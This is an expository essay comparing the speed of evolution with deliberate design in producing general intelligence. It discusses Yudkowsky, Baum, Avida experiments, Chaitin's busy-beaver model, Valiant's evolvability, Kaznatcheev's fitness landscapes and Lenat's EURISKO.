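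The argument also doesn't favour any particular method. Chalmers doubted that programmers would succeed by writing a mind directly and thought machine learning or artificial evolution more promising. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a variant in which people rerun evolution on computers. Whether that would work depends mainly on the cost of computing. To argue for design, one needs a reason to think that designers can do something evolution cannot.

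### Parts that are useful only together

Yudkowsky gave the most detailed reason in the 2002 draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He thought researchers had wasted decades looking for the single principle behind intelligence, which he saw as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another, as the organs of a body do. If he is right, the difficulty of building a mind depends mostly on how hard it is to get interdependent parts in place together.

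Natural selection is bad at assembling genes that are useful only together. Yudkowsky imagined a population in which five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each occur in 20% of individuals. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A gene that helps only alongside the other four would therefore almost never help, and selection could not favour it. If each gene occurred in 90% of individuals, 59% of them would have the full set. So a gene that depends on others can spread only after those others have become common. Since selection does not favour genes for their future usefulness, the others must have become common because they were useful for some other reason.

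On this account, evolution could produce general intelligence only after animals had acquired all its components for other purposes. The human line was therefore already very complex before it gained general intelligence. Designers can plan for the final system from the start. They can make several changes at once, including changes that would be harmful on their own, and can build a crude version of each component to fit others that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky therefore expected a designed AI to begin as a primitive general intelligence and become more complex afterwards.

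Yudkowsky thought that even a primitive mind, "complete but imbecilic", might need a tremendous amount of machinery. The advantage of building one first is that once its parts work together at all, whatever intelligence it has can help to build the rest, which is the idea behind seed AI. Almost all of the human brain, by contrast, evolved before there was any general intelligence for the older parts to adapt to.

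His best biological illustration is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and the 64 possible groups specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many groups are redundant. A designer might reassign one of the redundant groups to a new amino acid, making new kinds of protein possible. In a complex organism, a mutation that did this would alter every protein whose gene contains that group, and the organism would die unless millions of compensating changes happened at the same time. A programmer would replace the old symbol everywhere before giving it a new meaning. The genetic code is not completely fixed, however, since mitochondria and some microbes read a few groups differently.

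Yudkowsky summed up evolution as design and testing with zero intelligence. Mutations change the lowest level of the design, recombination is random, each test applies to a whole organism, and success depends on past conditions, with no reasoning about how they may change. He granted that organisms have become easier to improve, because some small genetic changes have large and orderly effects, and tissues that wire and repair themselves can adjust to a mutation elsewhere in the body. But he did not think this came close to replacing foresight.

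In the same paper, Yudkowsky limited the case for design. Evolution has had an immense amount of time to make small adjustments, and he thought that its total "design pressure" on the simpler levels of the brain probably exceeds what a reasonably sized team of programmers could apply. He expected designers to have the advantage in the overall architecture and in the higher levels of thought, which are so recent that selection has had little time to refine them.

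Seed AI was also "not a workaround" for the problem of general intelligence. A system that understands nothing cannot help design itself, so people must first build the interdependent parts and make them work together. The young AI could then improve only small pieces of itself, where the programmers could supply a clear measure of success. Yudkowsky allowed that some unnoticed barrier might prevent any amount of human design from specifying a mind, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can do so.

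One of his examples makes that possibility less remote. The human brain has an area for recognising faces, but people with damage to it also seem to lose the ability to acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise. A designer might leave this area out as a human peculiarity, and so remove something of general importance without being able to tell from the area's apparent purpose. Designers can plan several parts together, but this helps only if they know which parts are necessary.

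The computer scientist Jeff Clune described the same difficulty in *AI-GAs* (2019), arguing that even with a complete set of building blocks, combining them would remain an enormous task. A module may work well with some modules and badly with others, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as modules are added. Thirty optional modules, for example, can be included or left out in about a billion ways. Yudkowsky's designer needs enough understanding to avoid trying most of these combinations.

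Yudkowsky came to think the 2002 paper had borrowed too much from the human brain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that when a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was following the human design too closely, he replied that a completely alien mind would be too hard for people to build because they would not understand it. He later dismissed this as an excuse, because people who really understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any form, while people who do not understand flight think an aircraft needs feathers. By that standard, the paper's reliance on human architecture was a sign that he did not yet understand how intelligence works and was using evolution's results as a substitute.

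### How slow selection is

Yudkowsky quantified evolution's slowness in a 2007 essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. If carriers of a new gene have on average 1 + s times as many children as others in a population of N, the gene takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through the whole population, if it spreads at all. A single new copy has only about a 2s chance of spreading, because most new genes disappear by chance while they are still rare.

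| Population | Advantage | Generations to spread | Chance that one new copy spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 768 | 6% |
| 500,000 | 3% | 875 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,763 | 2% |

A helpful mutation can take longer to arise than to spread. With one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, a particular mutation arises about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If it gives a 3% advantage, it spreads only 6% of the times it arises, so the first successful copy takes about 1,700 generations on average to appear and about 920 more to spread.

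Genes that depend on each other add to the delay. If gene B gives a 5% advantage only to animals that have gene A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 1 in 1,000. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and posts it on the internet, where others can copy it immediately. Species cannot copy each other's adaptations this way, so a better venom that evolves in snakes does not spread to foxes.

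Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that learning little from each trial may not matter if trials are quick, as they can be on a fast computer. The second was that reasoning needs knowledge, and that where engineers know little, blind variation and selection may be the best method. Yudkowsky answered that genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary computation, were competitive with people at adjusting a shape to many criteria or writing a few dozen lines of code, and very poor at anything larger. However, the programmer with the free afternoon already understands what the hundred parts are for, so we cannot infer from the comparison how long the same programmer would need to design a mechanism that nobody understands.

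### Relating the two difficulties

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that each further improvement in intelligence should take intelligent engineers less effort than it took evolution. Engineers can get stuck where evolution did, but he saw no reason for them to get stuck where blind mutation went smoothly, because they have foresight, abstraction and the ability to work backwards from a goal.

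The wheel is his main example. A rotating wheel is very efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that supplies cells with most of their chemical fuel. Yet wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because there are few useful intermediate forms, especially in organs that have to grow from tissue. Engineers don't need those intermediate forms because they can imagine the whole design and build it.

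Yudkowsky wrote that evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but he found this less intimidating because a gene with a 3% advantage needs 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Those generations contain about 440 million individual lives, however, and many other genes can spread during the same period. Yudkowsky noted this parallelism and argued that the number of steps that must happen one after another limits evolution. His formula shows that each step was slow, but it doesn't measure how much useful structure all the steps have produced, which is what engineers would have to match.

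Yudkowsky also used the curves to argue about later progress. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to match modern humans, because evolution took far longer to reach *erectus* than to get from there to us. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so most of the work of producing a human brain seems to be in producing what the two species share. He admitted that the engineers' curve could have a different shape from evolution's even if it was lower everywhere. He thought this improbable because nobody had a specific reason to expect it, but that is a weak argument when neither curve's shape is known.

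### The genome as a compact program

Eric Baum, a physicist turned machine-learning researcher, thought general AI would be much harder to build than most writers on the subject supposed. In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) described the mind as a program that evolution compressed into DNA. He thought general AI would be so hard because, in his view, evolution did most of the computation needed to produce a mind, and the brain's own learning adds comparatively little.

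Baum's argument depends on the fact that random answers can hardly ever be compressed. If the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no questions were chosen at random, the chance that even one program of at most 1,000 bits would get them all right is below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹. A program that short which does get them all right has probably captured some regularity behind the questions, so it should also work on new ones. A longer program might merely have stored the answers. Baum thought that evolution, by testing a short genome against a vast number of problems, had found such a short program for dealing with the world.

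In the abstract of a talk at NASA, Baum compared the genome to compact source code and the brain to the running program made from it. Yudkowsky's figures fit this comparison. He put the genome at 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, and the brain's connections at a hundred trillion, which gives about one bit for every 17,000 connections. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram and must contain rules for building a brain that then organises itself. Baum argued that these rules restrict learning to meaningful possibilities, and that this is why children learn so quickly.

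Baum's *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2008) extended the claim to evolution. A single mutation can give a fly legs in place of antennae, or a second pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small organs it uses for balance. These mutations don't improve the fly, but each produces a complete, recognisable organ in a new place. Baum concluded that a sizable fraction of mutations produce something meaningful, though he gave no measurement.

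When a mutation lengthens a limb bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust to it as the embryo develops. Muscle cells attach themselves to whatever bone is there, nerves grow towards muscles, and vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. An engineer might instead specify each part separately, and then any useful change in the bones would need a matching change in each of the others. A lineage that has evolved parts that adjust to one another during development does not need five matching mutations, which weakens Yudkowsky's example of the five eye genes.

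Baum considered both obvious routes to AI "hopeless". People could not rerun evolution, because it had tested some 10⁴⁴ creatures, each interacting with the real world. (Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, reports a figure of 10³⁵ from the 2004 book, a billion times smaller.) They could not write the program by hand either. Finding the most compact program for a set of data is typically NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. A mind also seems to contain many ingenious modules, each of which might take a doctoral thesis to work out. Introspection does not help, because people can name the concepts they use and give examples of them without knowing how they work, much as they can open a word processor without knowing the code inside.

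The argument from NP-hardness would rule out evolving a mind as well as designing one. Evolution faced the same problem and must have found a program that was good enough without being the shortest, and engineers can do that too. Critics have also questioned the idea that the genome contains knowledge. Metapsychology's review of *What Is Thought?* criticizes Baum for assuming that almost anything can be "coded into" DNA, as if knowledge were an object in a container. This matters for anyone who hopes to copy that knowledge, because a gene's effect depends on the cell and surroundings in which it acts.

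Despite his pessimistic verdict, Baum proposed a practical method. People would divide a problem into concepts and supply examples of each, and a computer would search for a short module that computes each concept. Later searches could use the finished modules as single instructions, so no search would be very long. This resembles Solomonoff's ten stages of ten bits, with people choosing the stages. Baum also reported that, after analysing what slowed evolutionary programs down, he had started from random code and evolved programs that solved whole classes of difficult planning problems.

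A reader can accept Baum's picture of the genome and still reject his conclusion. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. On this view, engineers replace evolution and have to write only the code that corresponds to the genome. This is close to Turing's plan, and it works if that code is small enough to understand.

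Engineers built the leading AI systems of the 2020s roughly in this way, using fairly compact training code and having the systems learn from enormous amounts of data. Baum had warned that systems without a strong pressure towards compactness would memorise examples instead of generalising. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favour simple patterns even before training, which partly answers him. Baum's own theory provides another answer. In it, most of the difference between human and ape thinking consists of useful programs that people have discovered and passed on through language, and a machine can acquire much of this from human writing without evolving it. His case is stronger for abilities humans share with other animals, such as seeing and moving, because people never wrote those programs down.

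### Taking an evolved mind apart

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argued in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) that design and evolution are not easily combined. That would complicate any attempt to avoid the difficulty Baum saw in design by evolving an intelligence first and having engineers improve it afterwards. Engineers understand the parts of a designed system and can reuse them elsewhere, but such systems break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. Evolved systems can be complex and robust, but their parts are hard to understand, a problem Jurvetson called "subsystem inscrutability".

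His example was a number-sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved. It sorted well, but its code was mysterious. Jurvetson thought that taking it apart would have taught Hillis little about evolved programs in general. An evolved AI would be a black box whose makers knew only its inputs and outputs. They could not easily improve its inner workings or tell where one part ended and another began, so they could not move a part into a different system. Understanding it might take as much work as understanding the human brain.

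This is a serious problem for seed AI, which has to understand its own design. An evolved mind as intelligent as a human would be no better able to improve itself than a human is to improve a brain. It could make copies of itself, vary them and keep the best, but that would be more evolution, not the informed redesign Yudkowsky had in mind.

Jurvetson's explanation for the inscrutability is less certain than the observation itself. He appealed to Stephen Wolfram's theory of computational equivalence, which suggests that the only way to predict the result of an evolutionary process may be to run it. Even if that is true, it may still be possible to study the finished product. Biologists have learned a great deal about hearts without replaying their evolution, and Baum's flies show that some evolved systems have distinct modules that a single switch can turn on in a new place, although someone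 who knows the switch may still not know how to build a wing.

Methods other than evolution can also produce inscrutable systems. Jurvetson counted the training of neural networks among the methods inspired by evolution, and Turing had predicted that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. For a seed AI, the important distinction is between a design whose reasons somebody knows and one that has only passed tests, whether in nature or on a computer.

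### What a strong bias would mean for engineers

Some of these arguments hold no matter how biased evolution is. The formulas for the spread of a gene start from a mutation that already exists, so a bias towards useful mutations would make them appear sooner but not spread faster. Evolution would still not add a feature because it will be needed later, and there would still be no useful intermediate forms between large animals without wheels and large animals with them.

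Turing's second reason, that an experimenter can choose which changes to make, is easier to challenge. Choosing helps most if random changes usually ruin the machine. If mutations often produce complete limbs and working connections, as Baum believed, an experimenter who does not understand the machine may do worse than mutation.

How a strong search bias affects the claim that engineers can build whatever evolution built depends on where the bias came from. If each creature that ever lived counts as one trial, Baum's 10⁴⁴ creatures amount to 146 bits of search, and the smaller figure of 10³⁵ amounts to 116 bits. If at least one genome in 10⁴⁴ would produce a general intelligence, unbiased random search would be expected to find one in 10⁴⁴ trials. Nobody in this debate thinks such genomes are that common. If they are much rarer, search bias must have supplied the remaining bits.

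Part of that bias comes from the world. Similar proteins behave similarly because of chemistry, and an animal that sees slightly better usually catches slightly more food. Engineers who make small changes and keep the improvements can use such regularities without having to create them, provided that similar designs for their machines are also similar in quality. If most of the bias came from the world, Moravec's confidence would be reasonable, and foresight would be an extra advantage.

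The rest of the bias built up over earlier trials in the search itself, in genomes that direct development and make later mutations more useful. Engineers who start with an empty program do not inherit this bias. They would have to repeat the trials, copy the result from living brains or human writing, or understand it well enough to find a shorter way to produce it. A strong bias of this kind therefore helps evolution reach intelligence without, by itself, helping engineers do so.

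Yudkowsky and Baum could therefore agree on how strongly biased evolution is and still disagree about design, because they differ over how much of the bias lies in genomes and how easily people could replace it. A programmer can test part of this in a computer experiment by starting a population with no inherited machinery for development, rewarding simple functions before complex ones, and counting the trials until something complicated appears.

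## How fast cumulative selection builds complex functions, 1995-2019

In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and three co-authors published *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, an experiment using Avida. Avida is a computer platform on which small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time. Each program, or "digital organism", has a genome made of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 let it copy itself and the other 35 were blanks that did nothing.

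An organism could earn extra processing time, and so reproduce sooner, by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the result of a logic function. The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 elsewhere. The only logic instruction available was *nand*, which gives a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 elsewhere, so organisms had to build every other function from nands and instructions that move strings around. EQU needs at least five nands, and the shortest program the experimenters could write for it had 19 instructions.

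The experimenters rewarded nine functions. Performing a function that needs n nands multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. An output with even one wrong bit received no reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
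| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that received no reward for simpler functions never evolved EQU, even though they tested more genomes on average (21.5 million) than the populations that were rewarded for them (12.2 million). EQU therefore needed rewards for simpler functions, but not for any particular one. The 360 populations in the middle row covered all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once under each.

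Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage through all 111 steps from the ancestor to the first organism that could perform EQU. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the experimenters reversed that step. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route. A single mutation produced EQU, but the function depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions.

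Lenski and colleagues replied to the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful. They said that evolutionary theory requires this. The reply is fair, but the experiment, like the weasel program, cannot show that nature provides useful intermediate steps, because the experimenters built them in. They also supplied an ancestor that could already copy itself, spare room in its genome, and larger rewards for harder functions. They could set those rewards because they had worked out how many nands each function needs.

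The experiment also doesn't measure how large the advantage of stepping stones is. None of the 50 populations without stepping stones succeeded, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the data show only that stepping stones improve the rate at least eightfold. The real factor is probably far larger, but working out how it grows with the difficulty of the problem requires theory.

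### Programs that name large numbers

In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010) tried to prove a theorem about this growth. In his model, an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. There is one organism at a time, and a mutant replaces it only if the mutant's number is larger. A mutation can be any program that turns the current organism into a new one, and a mutation n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

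Chaitin measured progress with the *busy beaver function* BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the organisms can always improve further.

| How the search proceeds | Mutations tried before fitness reaches about BB(N) |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | about 2ᴺ |
| Mutations chosen by hand, in the best order | proportional to N |
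| Random mutations of the current organism | roughly N² |

The third row matters most. Chaitin's theorem says that with random mutations, fitness will reach BB′(N) "by mutation time roughly N²". BB′ is closely related to BB, and the two agree up to a change in N of order log N. The proof gives an upper bound of order N²(log N)^(1+ε) on the expected time, for any positive ε. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) accordingly describes the time as growing at a rate between quadratic and cubic.

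The proof uses the *halting probability* Ω, the chance that a program written by coin flips eventually stops. If we go through a list of all the programs that stop and add up their probabilities one by one, the total rises towards Ω. BB′(N) is the number of programs we must count before the first N binary digits of the total are right. An organism that contains a good lower bound on Ω can carry out this count and output the enormous result.

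Chaitin considers a family of mutations M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mₖ calculates the lower bound on Ω that corresponds to the organism's current number and raises it by 2⁻ᵏ. If the new bound is below Ω, the mutant outputs a larger number and replaces its parent. Otherwise it runs forever and the parent stays. Trying M₁ to Mₙ in order settles one binary digit of Ω at a time, like finding a number by repeatedly halving the range. This takes n mutations, which explains the second row.

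Random mutation finds the same sequence, but more slowly. The program for Mₖ is short because it only has to specify k, so Mₖ turns up about once in every k(log k)^(1+ε) mutations. Waiting for M₁, then M₂, and so on up to Mₙ therefore takes on the order of n² mutations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Other mutations may occur in between, but they do no harm because fitness never falls.

Rejecting a mutant that runs forever requires knowing that it will never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. Chaitin therefore assumes an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. He uses it to compare organisms, which he thought acceptable, and to discard mutations that never finish, which he thought "questionable". Even the comparisons are biologically unrealistic, because each test of an Mₖ supplies a digit of Ω that no physical environment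 could reliably provide.

The mutation Mₖ runs the organism, reads its result and calculates a better design, which no copying error in DNA does. Chaitin could not prove that random evolution was cumulative in his earlier model, where a mutation changed a few neighbouring bits. The low polynomial therefore depends on the mutation operator at least as much as on selection. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues later tested related non-uniform mutations on computers. Chaitin called his theory "at best" a sketch, and he had not shown that random evolution must be slower than choosing the mutations by hand.

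### Waiting for a new gene

Search is much slower with ordinary mutations and no advantage for partial progress. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how the time to discover a new function grows with the length L of a DNA sequence. In their basic model, a sequence performs the function if it differs from an ideal one in at most a fraction c of its letters, and all other sequences are equally fit. They proved that the expected time grows exponentially with L if c is below 3/4, and polynomially otherwise.

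The threshold is 3/4 because DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the ideal one at about a quarter of its positions. Suppose a sequence matches at 40%. The next mutation destroys a match with probability 0.4 and creates one with probability 0.2, since 60% of the letters are wrong and one in three replacements is right. Without selection, the sequence therefore drifts back towards 25%, where gains and losses balance. This drift leads away from any target that requires a better match than 25%, even if the target contains an astronomical number of sequences.

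If one population needs exponential time to complete the search, a polynomial number of separate populations searching in parallel will almost certainly fail to complete it in polynomial time. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to L, the length of the gene. Bacteria have had fewer than 10¹⁴ generations since life began, far fewer than a search that takes time exponential in L would need.

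Chatterjee and colleagues proposed the *regeneration process* as a way to avoid exponential time. In this process, gene duplication keeps producing copies of a sequence that is only k mutations from the target, where k does not depend on L. Most copies drift away and never return, so the expected time for any single copy is still exponential, but a polynomial number of copies is enough for one to reach the target.

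For example, two mutations can repair a gene of 1,000 letters that has two letters wrong. The first mutation corrects one of them with probability 2/3,000, and the second corrects the other with probability 1/3,000. About one copy in 4.5 million is therefore repaired by its first two mutations, even without selection. A large population of bacteria can easily supply that many copies, but not enough to try all of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 1,000 letters.

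The negative result assumes that fitness is flat outside the target. In the weasel program, selection favors sequences closer to the target at every distance, so the search time no longer grows exponentially with sequence length. The positive result requires a working relative of the new gene, so it explains how a genome with many genes gains more better than it explains how the first genes arose. Chatterjee and colleagues mention one exception, functions so common that random sequences often have them. For instance, David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new RNA enzyme from a pool of random RNA. Chatterjee and colleagues doubted that this could be a general solution for long sequences.

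### What selection can learn from a score

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, asked more broadly which kinds of behaviour selection can find in a reasonable time. In his theory of *evolvability*, published in 2009, an organism computes a response to each set of conditions it meets, such as which proteins to make. Its fitness depends on how often its response agrees with the ideal one. Each generation can include only a polynomial number of mutants, each tested on a polynomial number of cases. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal function within a polynomial number of generations, whichever function in the class is the ideal.

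*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) recounts that evolution in Valiant's sense is a special case of learning from examples. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman, working from an early version of the theory, proved that this kind of evolution is equivalent to a restricted form of *statistical query learning*. In that form, the learner can only propose a function and find out roughly how often it is right. It never sees an individual case with its correct answer. This makes precise Turing's remark that a teacher who gives only rewards and punishments can tell the pupil very little.

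A standard example shows how much such a learner can miss. Suppose there are 50 conditions, each present or absent, and the ideal response is "yes" when an odd number of the conditions in a particular subset are present. There are 2⁵⁰ such rules, about 10¹⁵, and any two of them agree in exactly half of all cases. A candidate that gets one condition wrong therefore scores no better than one that gets them all wrong, so selection can't favor partial progress toward the rule. But someone who sees about 60 individual cases with correct answers can almost always find the rule by solving a set of linear equations.

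For this problem, understanding has an exponential advantage over selection, which supports Yudkowsky's case for design more strongly than his comparison of speeds does. But the engineer must already know what kind of rule to look for, and it is unclear how many natural problems are like this one. Kaznatcheev remarked in 2013 that all the work on Valiant's model had come from computer scientists and none from biologists.

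### Slopes that take too long to climb

When Wright introduced the fitness landscape, he assumed that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" and worried only about how a species might get from a low peak to a higher one. Kaznatcheev showed that selection can fail to reach even the nearest peak on a landscape where every step toward it increases fitness.

Kaznatcheev considered n genes with two variants each, and a population that moves uphill one mutation at a time. If the better variant of each gene is the same whatever the other genes are, every uphill path has at most n steps. If which variant is better depends on the other genes, the population may have to reverse earlier changes repeatedly. He proved that some landscapes have a single peak and an uphill path of fewer than n steps from every genotype, yet a population that takes uphill steps at random needs on average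 a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n. Nothing about the next step distinguishes the short path from the long ones.

Always taking the best available step does not help in general. On one of Kaznatcheev's landscapes, with 120 genes and a single peak, this rule takes 2⁶¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, to reach the peak. At one step per second, the climb would take longer than the age of the universe. Unbiased random search would need about 2¹²⁰ trials to find the peak. Selection therefore has about 52 bits of bias here, even if every step means testing all 120 possible mutants, but it still takes too long to reach the peak.

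Other landscapes have no short path to a peak. In the *NK model*, which biologists often use for rugged landscapes, the contribution of each of N genes to fitness depends on K other genes. Kaznatcheev proved that with K = 2, some starting points have only exponentially long paths to any peak. He also proved that, on an assumption most computer scientists accept, no efficient process can find a local peak on all such landscapes, even with sex, large mutations or harmful steps. In 2019 he published the wider argument in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, concluding that populations can go on improving indefinitely even if their environment never changes.

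Such landscapes can arise even when few pairs of genes interact. If the interactions between genes form a tree, with no loops, no uphill path is longer than n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. But Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built a chain of small groups of genes, eight to a group, on which every uphill path from one starting point is exponentially long.

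These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. Kaznatcheev compares two yeast genes. Biologists found no improvement among 981 single mutations of the first, so it appears to sit on a peak, but they found two clear improvements among 207 mutations of the second. The second gene may be on a hard landscape or partway up an easy one, or its surroundings may have changed recently. A population can keep getting better on a hard landscape without reaching the best point, or even a peak.

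### Bits per generation

Another measure of selection's speed is how much information a population can gain per generation. If half of all offspring survive and there is no sex, selection can at most double the best genome's share each generation. If that genome starts as one in 1,024, it needs at least ten generations to take over. Picking one out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the population gains at most one bit per generation.

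The weasel program is subject to the same kind of limit. Elsberry's version kept one copy out of 250, which allows at most eight bits per generation, and it gained 133 bits in 41 generations, or 3.2 bits per generation. Even such seemingly slow rates give an exponential advantage over unbiased random search, which has to double its trials for each additional bit.

In 1995 Robert Worden argued that a limit of this kind also holds with sexual reproduction. He claimed that the genetic information expressed in any trait cannot grow faster than the selection pressure on that trait allows, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a different answer, using a model in which a genome has G positions, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. In this model, a population gains up to about one bit per generation without recombination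 and on the order of √G bits with it.

In a population of random genomes with G = 10,000, an average of 5,000 positions are right, with a standard deviation of 50. If the better half survives, the survivors average about 40 more correct positions than the original population. Without sex, their descendants are nearly copies of them, and selection soon uses up the differences. Sex restores most of the spread by combining positions from two parents in each child, so the next round of selection can again gain dozens of positions. A sexual population therefore gets nearly every position right within a few hundred generations, compared with about 5,000 generations if it gained one position per generation.

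Worden replied that MacKay's result depends on adding up the effects of separate positions in the genome, which he considered too unrealistic for any real organism. His objection has merit, because additive fitness gives the smoothest of Kaznatcheev's landscapes, where selection is fast anyway. If positions interact strongly, mixing two good genomes can easily produce a bad one.

This dispute overturned a calculation of how much genetic information selection can maintain. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that if two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection supplies three bits, and that mammals manage about one bit per generation. Copying errors change about one DNA letter in 10⁸ per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. Selection could then maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful letters, or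 25 megabytes, a thirtieth of the 750 megabytes in the whole genome. That would also limit how much inherited design engineers have to match.

Yudkowsky found MacKay's reasoning persuasive enough to test his own argument with a simulation, and the results contradicted his argument. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky's error was in how he counted deaths. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about √N, and those with the most are most likely to die. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations therefore lowers the average by about 0.8√N, so one death can eliminate many mutations.

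With an error rate of one in 10⁸, the corrected rule gives a limit of about 10¹⁶ letters, far more than the three billion in the human genome. This assumes random mating and perfectly efficient selection, so the true limit is presumably lower. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* adds that the argument's failure does not show that the genome contains more than 25 megabytes of meaningful information. It means only that engineers cannot use this calculation to determine how much there is.

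### When the advantage is exponential

How much selection gains over random search depends mainly on how many changes a lineage must accumulate before selection favours any of them. The 100-bit program built in ten stages was one example. If a function requires 100 correct choices between two options, and selection keeps each block of g choices once the whole block is correct, finding the function takes at most (100/g) × 2ᵍ trials.

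| Choices between rewards (g) | Trials | Bits of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 92 |
| 5 | 640 | 91 |
| 20 | 5.2 million | 78 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 49 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0 |

The advantage is exponential if the gaps stay short as the function becomes more complex. A larger function then only needs more blocks, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If the gaps grow with the function, the number of trials grows exponentially even with selection. The Avida populations that earned rewards only for EQU were close to the case in the last row of the table, as is a learner facing the odd-number rule.

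The calculation assumes that the population keeps the blocks it has found while it searches for the next one. Selection on the simpler functions preserved these blocks in Avida, and gene duplication preserves them in the regeneration process. The calculation also assumes that later blocks do not undo earlier ones, but they do on Kaznatcheev's winding landscapes.

Nobody has measured the longest gap on the way to a brain. Its length depends on both what selection rewards and the mutation operator, because a single mutation can do more than change one letter. A duplication copies a whole gene, and the mutations in Baum's flies put a complete pair of wings in a new place. If such changes are common, a single mutation can carry a lineage across a gap that would stop a search limited to one-letter changes.

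## How variation itself favours some outcomes, 1980-2026

Large changes, such as a duplicated gene or a misplaced pair of wings, do not happen more often when they would be useful. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat proposed that life began with random mutation, but that genomes gradually acquired *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, that favoured changes likely to be useful. Lineages with good heuristics would have had more viable offspring, so the heuristics would have spread with them. Lenat drafted the idea in *The PLAUSIBLE Mutation of DNA* (1978) and published it in a longer report in 1980.

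Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), suggested that DNA might contain rules that guide mutation. His example was a rule that makes a wider birth canal more likely whenever a mutation enlarges the skull, though he admitted that human DNA seems to lack it. He called the hypothesis radical and did not know whether it was biologically valid. His evidence came from EURISKO, a program that learned heuristics by trying them out. In one task, simulated animals competed and the fittest left mutated offspring. Whenever an improved animal had changed in two features at once, the program made later mutations of the first feature more likely to change the second as well. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears.

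Lenat reports that this simulated evolution made almost no progress with random mutation but progressed quickly with heuristics. He doesn't give the counts needed to calculate the bias in bits. Linked mutations would weaken Yudkowsky's argument about the five eye genes, because parts that are useful only together could appear together, though the first successful combination would still have to arise by chance.

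EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game whose players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters with around ten values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. At first the program changed its fleets at random. After each simulated battle, it compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into candidate design rules. It tested these on earlier battles and used the rules that passed to restrict later mutations. Its fleet changed from 20 large ships to 96 smaller ones with heavy armour and many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, a new design won in 1982.

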